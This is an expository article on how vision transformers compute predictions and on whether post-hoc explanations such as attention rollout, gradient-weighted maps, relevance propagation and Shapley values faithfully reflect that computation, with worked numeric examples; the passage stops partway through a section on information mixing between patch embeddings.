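# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations for vision transformer predictions

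## How does a vision transformer reach a prediction, and what is a faithful explanation of it?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and passes information among them to predict, for example, what kind of object a photograph shows. ViTs are now widely used in computer vision, including in medicine and driving, where someone may need to inspect or contest a decision. A ViT outputs only a class, so researchers have developed methods that compute an explanation from the trained network afterwards, such as a heatmap over the image or a weighted list of visual patterns. These post-hoc explanations are faithful to the degree that they match what the network computed, though people disagree about how to define that match precisely.

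### From pixels to a class

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the ViT as a nearly unmodified copy of the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, had built for machine translation. The smallest of their three ViTs, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the resolution they trained on, and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model cuts the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix and obtains a vector of 768 numbers, the patch embedding. (That both lists have length 768 is an accident of the patch size. With 32-pixel patches the first would have 3,072 numbers and the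 second still 768.)

Before the first layer, the model adds to each patch embedding a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid, since nothing else in the sequence records it. The model also puts an extra learned vector, the class token (written [CLS]), at the front, bringing the sequence to 197 vectors, or tokens. At this stage the class token is the same for every image, so it contains no information about the photograph.

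Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. It then computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV .$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices whose $i$-th rows are the query, key and value of token $i$, $d$ is the length of a query or key (64 in ViT-Base), and $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped. $QK^{\top}$ therefore contains 197 by 197 dot products, one for each ordered pair of tokens. The softmax exponentiates every entry and divides each result by the total for its row, so that each row contains positive numbers that sum to 1. Entry $A_{ij}$ is token $i$'s attention weight on token $j$, and row $i$ of the output is the average of all 197 values, weighted by row $i$ of $A$.

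Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-dimensional vectors has variance 64. Its typical size would then be about 8, and one token would often receive nearly all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes training gradients extremely small, so they scaled the dot products down.

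Each layer of ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs (12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token) and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that even in the lowest layers, some heads average over nearby patches and others over most of the image, so a patch's vector can soon contain information from elsewhere in the image. One head produces 38,809 weights for one image, and the 144 heads together produce about 5.6 million, so any single "attention map" shows a small selection of these weights or summarizes them heavily.

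A layer adds its results to the vectors it received and does not overwrite them:

$$z'_{\ell}=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_{\ell}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell}))+z'_{\ell}.$$

In these equations, $z_{\ell}$ is the stack of 197 vectors after layer $\ell$, MSA is the multi-head attention just described, and LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes every token separately, so only attention moves information between patches. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as a "communication channel" that each part of the network reads from and writes to. After twelve layers, the class token's vector is its starting value plus 24 added vectors, twelve from attention and twelve from the MLPs.

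The classifier uses only the class token's final vector. It normalises this vector, applies a linear layer to get one score per class, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The patch vectors that leave the twelfth layer therefore play no part in the prediction. Patches influence it only through what the class token picks up from them during attention, and the last attention step uses the patch vectors from the eleventh layer. An explanation built from the final patch vectors therefore depends on how closely they resemble the earlier ones that influenced the prediction.

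### Explaining a model, or building one that explains itself

Anyone with the weights can reproduce every number in this computation, but an explanation has to leave most of them out. Researchers know the network exactly at the level of matrix multiplications, yet that knowledge does not by itself explain why the network behaves as it does, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the strange feature of the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

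Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot agree with the model everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time and users cannot tell when, they have little reason to rely on it. For high-stakes uses, Rudin recommended building models whose form makes them interpretable. In vision, these include prototype classifiers, which compare parts of an image with learned typical parts and add up the similarities, and concept bottleneck models, which compute the prediction from a layer of named concepts.

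However, the advice doesn't help someone who has to account for a ViT already in service, because a concept bottleneck model is meant to replace the original network, as Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. A built-in explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other. ViTs provide a good example. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) found that classifiers that attribute their decisions to separate parts of an object depend heavily on evidence that attention had brought in from outside those parts.

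Post-hoc explanations come in two main forms. An attribution scores every pixel or patch for its influence on the prediction, and the user sees the scores as a heatmap. A concept explanation lists recurring visual patterns, such as a colour, a texture or a body part, and how much each mattered. A method may represent a concept as a direction or a cluster in the space of embeddings, or as a probability distribution. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) proposed PACE, a method for ViTs that uses probability distributions. Concept explanations are meant to address a limitation of heatmaps, which show where the influential parts of an image are but not what about them mattered. Rudin illustrates this limitation with two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same.

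### Faithful and convincing are different properties

Most of the later work relies on a distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg drew when writing about language models. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

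They also argued that human judgement should stay out of tests of faithfulness, because an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the word highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Anyone who could tell which explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. They add that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation loses information, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness.

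Image studies vary in how well they separate plausibility from faithfulness. *There is More to Attention* (2025) compares ViT heatmaps with records of where people looked in the same images. It treats the match as a measure of plausibility only and tests faithfulness separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) shows why this separation matters. It examines explanation-guided learning, in which training steers a model's explanations, on images with a deliberately planted shortcut. Models whose explanations became more plausible did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations. Supplementary experiments with ViTs suggested the same.

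### Three meanings of "faithful"

"Reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction" is still loose, and researchers have tightened it in at least three ways.

On one reading, an explanation is faithful if the prediction can be recovered from it. Wang and colleagues test this by giving each image a list of concept strengths and fitting a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to reproduce the ViT's predicted class from the list alone. The classifier's accuracy is the faithfulness score. Kumar and Ahuja define the idea more generally. Let $\phi(X)$ be the model's output for image $X$, let $E(X)$ be the explanation, and let $s$ be a surrogate, a function that maps explanations to outputs. The explanation is completely faithful if $s(E(X))=\phi(X)$ for every $X$, and otherwise the average discrepancy measures how far it falls short. They insist that $s$ be simple because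 it represents the mental work a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction, and a complicated surrogate may recover predictions that no reader could.

Others care about influence. For Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, the scores in a heatmap should represent the effect of the pixels on the prediction. They replace a group of pixels $G$ with the image's mean value and record

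$$p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x_{G}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicted for the original image $x$, and $x_{G}$ is the altered image. A group with higher scores should produce a larger drop, and the wider the gap in scores, the more firmly one should expect a gap in the drops. Perturbation tests of this kind need only the model's inputs and outputs.

The strictest definition of faithfulness requires an explanation to match the model's mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values that follow from the explanation must also be close to the model's activations at each layer. An explanation can have the first without the second in practice, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures them separately.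 It identifies circuits, which are small sets of internal features linked from layer to layer. In a standard ViT, the best circuits scored 94.1% on how much of the model's output they accounted for, against 30.2% for random circuits. They scored 54.5%, against 35.6% for random circuits, on whether switching off a feature lowers the later features it is supposed to drive. The two measures use different scales, so 54.5% does not mean the circuits failed, but their lead over random circuits is much smaller for the internal links than for the output.

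Agreement on outputs also cannot settle questions about mechanism, even in principle. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, an assumption underlying much of the testing literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, proved that a single small transformer architecture can carry out the same optimal classification rule in several ways, which differ in what can be decoded from the individual patch tokens. Although this is a toy setting, the counterexample is enough to refute the assumption.

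### A bird and the water behind it

A well-known dataset of birds cut from one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another illustrates the differences. In the usual training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). *AIM* (2025) also uses a version in which every bird appears on its matching background. Suppose a ViT trained on that version has learned to use only the background, so water raises the score for "waterbird", trees raise the score for "landbird", and the bird has no effect on either score.

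Suppose a concept explanation attributes the predictions to the shape of the bird's body. On images like those in training, body shape and background always go together, so a surrogate can recover every prediction from body shape. The explanation then fully meets the recovery standard, and most people would find it plausible. But painting over the bird doesn't change the prediction, while replacing the lake with a forest flips it, so the explanation fails on both influence and mechanism. Its recovery score also depends on the images used to test it. The score would be 95% on the usual training set but 50%, the same as chance, on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. Rudin made the same argument about criminal justice. A rule based on race can closely mimic a model that uses only age and criminal history, because they are correlated with race, but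 the rule still misdescribes what the model computes.

A heatmap can also fail in the opposite way, by correctly showing what influenced a prediction but giving too little information to recover it. If a model classifies birds by their background, an accurate heatmap puts all its weight there. A gull on a lake and a similar-sized landbird in front of trees then produce nearly the same map, with high scores around the bird and low scores on it. A surrogate that receives only these scores has little information to distinguish the classes. A person who lays the map over the photograph can see the water and guess the class, but only because the photograph supplies the information missing from the map.

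Even an explanation that passes on both counts may have the mechanism wrong. Suppose the explanation is that water caused the prediction and that the class token collected this evidence from the water patches in the last layer. The network might instead copy the information into the bird patches early on, and the class token might read it from those patches. Tests on inputs and outputs might not reveal the mistake. An engineer who tried to fix the model by cutting the last-layer attention to the water patches would discover it, because the predictions would not change.

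Influence can also be judged by more than one standard. Suppose an image has water on both sides of a bird, either side is enough for the prediction "waterbird", and an explanation marks only the left side as important. The left side is sufficient, because the model still predicts "waterbird" when everything else is removed, but it is not necessary, because the prediction also stays the same when only the left side is removed. Heatmaps handle such cases badly because they score each region as if it contributed independently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common measures of sufficiency and necessity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They do not conclude that one of the measures is wrong. In their view, a marked region is ambiguous until someone specifies what the marking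 means, and that choice has to follow from the explanation's purpose. This seems right for choosing between sufficiency and necessity, but it helps less with choosing between influence and mechanism, which they class as a possible dispute about the concept itself. The purpose can still rule out some evidence. If someone wants to know how the bird classifier will treat a gull in a car park, a perfect recovery score on photographs of lakes does not help.

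## How are heatmaps over patches made, and why can they mislead?

A heatmap for ViT-Base starts as 196 numbers, one per patch. Software arranges them in a 14 by 14 grid, enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the photograph, and colours it. The smoothing makes almost any 196 numbers look like a deliberate outline, so a heatmap's appearance is poor evidence that it is faithful. Its faithfulness depends on how the numbers were calculated.

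### An attention weight is not a contribution

The heatmap that takes the least computation comes from the model's own attention. In the last layer, each head has a row of weights for the class token's attention to every patch. Averaging the rows across the twelve heads and dropping the class token's weight on itself leaves 196 numbers, one per patch. Anyone who reads this map as an explanation assumes that a patch matters in proportion to the attention it receives.

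However, an attention weight only sets how much of a patch's value vector enters the class token. What that vector then does to the class score is a separate matter. Take three patches with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose their value vectors add 0.1, 1.0 and −2.0 to the score for "waterbird" per unit of weight. Their contributions are

$$0.6\times 0.1=0.06,\qquad 0.3\times 1.0=0.30,\qquad 0.1\times(-2.0)=-0.20,$$

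which add up to 0.16. The first patch gets the most attention and has the smallest effect. The third gets the least attention and counts against the class, which a map of attention weights can't show because a softmax never produces a negative number.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the mismatch in a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with the class token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. They argue that the correlation is weaker in higher layers because the vectors there have already mixed information from many words, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the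 word that started there.

### Following attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. A layer adds its attention output to the vectors it received, so they average each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part that passes through unchanged. Then they multiply across layers:

$$\tilde A_\ell=\tfrac12\bar A_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots\tilde A_1 .$$

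Here $\bar A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ averaged over heads, and $L$ is the number of layers. The class token's row of the product is the heatmap.

In a two-layer example, the class token puts 0.8 of its second-layer attention on patch p and 0.2 on patch q. In the first layer, p puts 0.9 of its attention on q and 0.1 on itself, q attends only to itself, and the class token splits its attention equally between p and q. Rollout's multiplication gives p a score of 0.345 and q a score of 0.405, with the remaining 0.25 on the class token. The class token gives p four times as much attention as q in the second layer, but q scores higher because much of what the class token reads from p came from q.

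In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller in a second text model, which classified the sentiment of sentences. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients rather than with the effect of blanking out words, and the correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout makes several assumptions that need not hold for a ViT. It treats the attention output and the unchanged vector as equally important in every layer, even if one is much longer than the other. It also weights all heads equally and ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, so the three-patch problem remains. Because rollout doesn't use a class score, it gives the same map for "dog" and "cat" when a photograph contains both.

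Some papers accept these limits and claim less for rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout reflects how the model routes information more closely than gradient-based maps do, but notes that it is not class-specific. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors change. Both readings seem defensible, but under either one, a rollout map doesn't explain why the model chose one class over another.

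Averaging over heads can also hide a strong signal from one head among weak signals from eleven others. To avoid this, *There is More to Attention* runs rollout separately for each head number, from the first layer to the last, and keeps only entries at least $K$ standard deviations above that head's mean. It then adds these entries across heads, weighting each head by its largest value. A class-specific version multiplies the attention weights by gradients before the rollout.

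The maps are cleaner, but the filter assumes that rare, high attention is informative. Following head 3 from layer to layer is also arbitrary. Each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads, so the third head of one layer has no particular link to the third head of the next. Renumbering the heads within one layer and reordering the output matrix to match would change the heatmap without changing the function the network computes.

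Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that multiplying other layer-by-layer scores in the same way can shrink the results towards zero when the scores are small. One such method, which also sets negative scores to zero, gave almost blank maps on a base-size ViT and did worse than random scores. To avoid this, they start the underlying attribution method at each layer in turn, from the middle of the network onwards, and add up the resulting maps. They chose the middle layer because it worked well in their evaluations, so the choice may not suit every model.

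### Using gradients to bring in the class

Gradients make the heatmap specific to a class, because each one measures how fast the score for a chosen class would change if one attention weight changed slightly. In the three-patch example, the gradients are 0.1, 1.0 and −2.0, so multiplying each by its attention weight gives the contributions 0.06, 0.30 and −0.20.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, built a simple method on this product. For class score $y_c$ and $H$ heads, they compute for each layer

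$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\right)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign clips negative entries to zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix and accumulates scores from the first layer to the last, and its class-token row is the heatmap. The gradients reduce the influence of heads that have little effect on the class score. But the clipping turns the third patch's −0.20 into 0, so a patch that lowers the "waterbird" score looks the same as a patch of blank sky.

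In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) describe an earlier, more elaborate version that multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. They thresholded the maps and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of objects in 4,276 photographs. The method classified 79.7% of pixels correctly, against 73.5% for rollout. It still classified 78.3% correctly when they used only the attention layer closest to the output, so most of the gain came from combining gradients with relevance and little from chaining layers. This comparison, too, tests whether the heatmap locates the object, so a faithful heatmap should do badly on it if the model recognises birds by their background.

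All gradient methods use the slope at the original image to measure what a patch contributed. This fails when evidence is redundant, as with the bird that has water on both sides. If either side alone is more than enough to keep the score at its maximum, slightly changing one side doesn't affect the score. Both gradients are then zero, so the heatmap marks neither side, even though the water is the entire reason for the prediction.

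Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, restored the negative scores with a method called BiCAM. For patch $j$ in layer $\ell$, it computes

$$m_j^{(\ell)}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{h,j}^{(\ell)}\left(v_{h,j}^{(\ell)}\cdot w_h^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a softened version of the class token's attention weight, $v$ is the patch's value vector, and $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to what that head delivers to the class token. BiCAM adds these scores over the last two thirds of the layers, eight of twelve in ViT-Base, and clips nothing. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" marks the elephant as supporting the class and the zebra as opposing it, and the map for "zebra" reverses the pattern. BiCAM also scored better than three older methods when Su and Luo removed patches in order of importance.

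The softening deserves more suspicion than it has received. Su and Luo divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax, which evens out the weights but produces values the network never used. In the three-patch example, this changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The contributions become 0.05, 0.33 and −0.39, so the patch that opposes the class is now the strongest of the three, and the total falls from 0.16 to almost zero. Su and Luo chose the temperature largely because the maps then fit the objects better. On a dataset of everyday scenes, the overlap between map and object rose from 0.105 without softening to 0.370 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. A better fit is a weak reason to soften the weights when the aim is to report what the model computed, though it is a good one for finding objects.

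*FocusViT* (2026) also combines attention with class gradients. It weights each head separately and leaves out layers according to a faithfulness check on validation data, so its cut-off is fitted to the model rather than fixed as in SkipPLUS and BiCAM. A good result on a similar faithfulness test is therefore partly due to how the layers were selected.

### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the class score as a fixed amount, called relevance, to hand back through the network layer by layer. Their conservation rule requires every layer to hold the same total,

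$$f(x)=\sum_k R_k^{(\ell+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)}=\cdots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the score and $R_d^{(1)}$ is the relevance of input pixel $d$. Within a layer, a unit $k$ shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k .$$

Unit $i$ contributes its input $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, and the relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of the shares it gets back. These scores are appealing because they are measured on the same scale as the class score. A patch with relevance 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the class score, whereas a rollout value of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any quantity in the output.

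Conservation alone guarantees little, as Bach and colleagues pointed out. One of their counterexamples shares the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the three-patch example, that rule gives about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.06. These add up to 0.16 as required, but the patch that opposed the class now supports it. Relevance scores can also be extreme and still add up to the right total. If a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, and that 1 carries one unit of relevance, proportional sharing assigns 100 to one input and −99 to the other. Chefer and colleagues found this problem at the points in a transformer where a layer's output is added to its input, and they rescaled the relevance to limit it.

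Attention multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the image, so researchers must also decide how to divide the relevance between them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced the rule now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the three-patch example, CP-LRP returns exactly 0.06, 0.30 and −0.20. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between weights and values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys that produced the weights.

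The disagreement can change which patches receive relevance. Suppose a patch of reeds contributes nothing to "waterbird" directly but causes the class token to attend to the bird. CP-LRP assigns the reeds no relevance for this because it treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP can assign them relevance, but it has to replace the softmax with a linear approximation. A softmax over $N$ equal scores returns $1/N$ for each, even when all the scores are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues treat part of its output as a built-in constant that absorbs relevance. Some of the class score is therefore not assigned to any patch.

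*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the results of equal splitting also depend on how the computation is written. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24. The paper also compared two small digit classifiers with identical weights and outputs that differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP maps correlated at 0.79, although maps of the same function should match exactly.

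On BERT, a text transformer, they compared relevance with the effect of removing single words. For short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but for full-length reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. This is some evidence that freezing the attention weights harms faithfulness less than a poor approximation of the softmax does, though the models were not ViTs. Removing single inputs is also an imperfect reference, since in the product example it assigns 24 to each input, 72 in all, for an output of 24.

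Position vectors can also absorb relevance, since part of the score is due to a patch's location rather than its content. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier propagation methods for transformers left out this positional part, so they failed to conserve relevance at the last step.

### Averaging over every combination of patches

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. For heatmaps, the patches are the team and the class score is the earnings. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the model sees only the patches in set $S$. The Shapley value of patch $j$ among $n$ patches is

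$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all patches and $|S|$ is the number of patches in $S$. This is the average change in the score when patch $j$ joins, taken over all orders in which the patches could arrive. The values add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for no patches at all, and they don't depend on the network's internal arrangement.

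The three-patch example shows how much the change of question matters. Suppose that hiding a patch removes it from the softmax, so the remaining weights grow to sum to 1, and that the score is 0 with no patches. Without the first patch, the weights 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the "waterbird" score rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The first patch had the most attention and made a positive contribution, but removing it raises the score because most of its attention moves to the second patch, which adds more to the score per unit of attention.

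| How the score is computed | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight times value (also CP-LRP) | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| The same with negatives clipped | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Drop in score when the patch is removed | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.88 | −0.92 |

The second and last rows both add up to 0.16, but they disagree about which patch matters most because they measure different things. Weight times value divides up the score from this one computation, while the Shapley value also counts the scores that other sets of patches would give, including −2.0 for the third patch alone. A user who sees only the coloured map can't tell which quantity it shows.

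Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for a real ViT, since 196 patches form about 10<sup>59</sup> subsets. Researchers instead sample a limited number of arrival orders, usually over larger segments of the image, or train a second network to predict the values. Su and Luo report that training one such network, ViT-Shapley, took 19 hours for a dataset with only ten classes. Shapley values also depend on the model's score being meaningful when only some patches are present. Incomplete photographs are rare in training, so many of the averaged scores describe the model's behaviour on images unlike those it was trained on.

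### When the architecture breaks the rules

Many newer ViTs don't have the fixed grid and class token that these methods rely on. Swin limits attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less compute. Rollout is undefined on both, and relevance propagation needs a rule for every unfamiliar layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this with DynamicLRP, which passes relevance back through the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients.

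Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduced the problem to four types of operation, each with one rule:

- A linear map shares relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, with extra weight on positive ones.
- A product of two image-dependent quantities, such as attention weights and values, holds one of them fixed and sends all the relevance through the other, as in CP-LRP.
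- A normalisation or gate holds its divisor or gate value fixed.
- A reindexing step, such as cutting the grid into windows, moves relevance along with the numbers.

If every step conserves relevance, so does any chain of steps. Merging four patches in Swin, for example, is a reindexing step followed by a linear map, so it needs no rule of its own. To explain a new architecture, an engineer only has to label its layers with the four types. The explanation then takes one forward and one backward pass.

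Nishankar and colleagues also applied AttnLRP to these architectures using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. They recorded the ratio of total relevance at the input to the class score, and how often the map's highest point fell on the labelled object, over 100 images. This ratio should be 1.

| Model | AttnLRP, extended: on object | AttnLRP, extended: total | HiLRP: on object | HiLRP: total |
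|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zeros arise because doubling all the inputs to a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. Relevance computed as input times gradient adds up to the effect of scaling all the inputs together, which here is zero, so positive and negative scores cancel. This failure isn't visible in the heatmap, which still has a highest point, and on EfficientViT-B2 that point lay on the object 93% of the time. Holding the layer's divisor fixed removes the cancellation, and HiLRP's software stops with an error if this rule isn't applied to every normalisation layer.

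The larger comparison covers 14 existing methods on ten architectures, two of them convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters. Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a network's last spatial feature map by gradients, put its highest point on the object in every Swin image but in only 55% of images for EfficientViT-B2. Rollout worked on just two of the ten models, with 64% and 48%. HiLRP ran on all eight ViTs and had the highest average, 91%. (The commonly reported Faithfulness Correlation could not separate the methods at all.)

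HiLRP stands out more for the range of architectures it covers than for its accuracy. On the original ViT-Base, it scored 70%, below AttnLRP's 78% and Grad-CAM's 93%. Nishankar and colleagues describe its results as the most even across architectures, but LIME's scores ranged only from 80% to 90% on the same eight ViTs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. They also compared maps with sampled Shapley values on 50 images. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM, but on Swin and PVT-v2 the two methods were too close to tell apart.

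The table also shows that between 23% and 87% of the class score is missing at the pixels with HiLRP. Conservation is exact for the tokens in the operations covered by the proof, but the extra weight on positive contributions in the first layers changes the total. The user chooses this weight, which affects how every map looks and, on EfficientViT-B2, whether the total stays within reasonable bounds. MobileViT-v2 falls outside the four types because it normalises over the whole image at once. Nishankar and colleagues tried a rule for this, but it made the maps worse without improving conservation.

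Their test images also make it easy for a heatmap to highlight the right place, because most show one large object near the centre. A fixed bright blob in the middle of the frame, generated without using the photograph, beat every real method on two of their measures of overlap with the object.

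## Does a patch's embedding describe only that patch?

Every layer of a ViT passes information between positions, so by the late layers a patch's embedding may also describe other parts of the image. In a photo of a bird on water, the embedding of a water patch may describe the bird more than the water. Attention maps and concept explanations nevertheless treat a vector deep inside the model as a description of the patch where it began. BiCAM, for example, scores a patch from that position's vectors in the last two thirds of the layers, and concept methods use a patch's embedding to identify what the patch shows.

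### How attention mixes the patches

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, study this mixing in a stripped-down transformer that has only attention and the residual stream. Each layer turns the embedding $p_i$ of patch $i$ into

$$p_i'=p_i+\alpha_i\,t+\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j ,$$

where $t$ is the class token's vector, $\alpha_i$ is the patch's attention weight on the class token, and $A_{ij}$ is its weight on patch $j$.

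This mixing adds up quickly. For a simple example, we can ignore the class token and assume that every water patch gives 0.2 of its attention to the bird and 0.8 to other water, while the bird patches attend only to one another. After one layer, a water patch holds 1.8 units of water and 0.2 of bird, so it is 10% bird. Each further layer multiplies the water share by 0.9, so after twelve layers the embedding is 28% water and 72% bird.

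Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for the class token. They assume that its direction stays fixed, that its length doubles at each layer, and that every patch gives it at least $\varepsilon$ of its attention. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between a patch embedding and the class token, divided by the class token's length. Then

$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell ,$$

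so the patches all drift towards copies of the class token. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the factor is again 0.9 per layer. A trained ViT also has value matrices and MLPs, which can slow this drift or reverse it. The proof therefore shows that leakage between patches happens easily, but only experiments can show how much of it there is.

### Reading the head from the wing

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested whether the embedding of one body part contains information about the others. They used CUB, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels such as bill shape and wing colour. For each part, they averaged the final embeddings of the patches that cover it, then trained a linear classifier on the average to predict the labels of every part. If each embedding described only its own part, the head's embedding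 would predict bill shape much better than the wing's embedding would. With DINOv3, a ViT trained without labels, the matching part's advantage was only 0.019 on a precision scale from 0 to 1.

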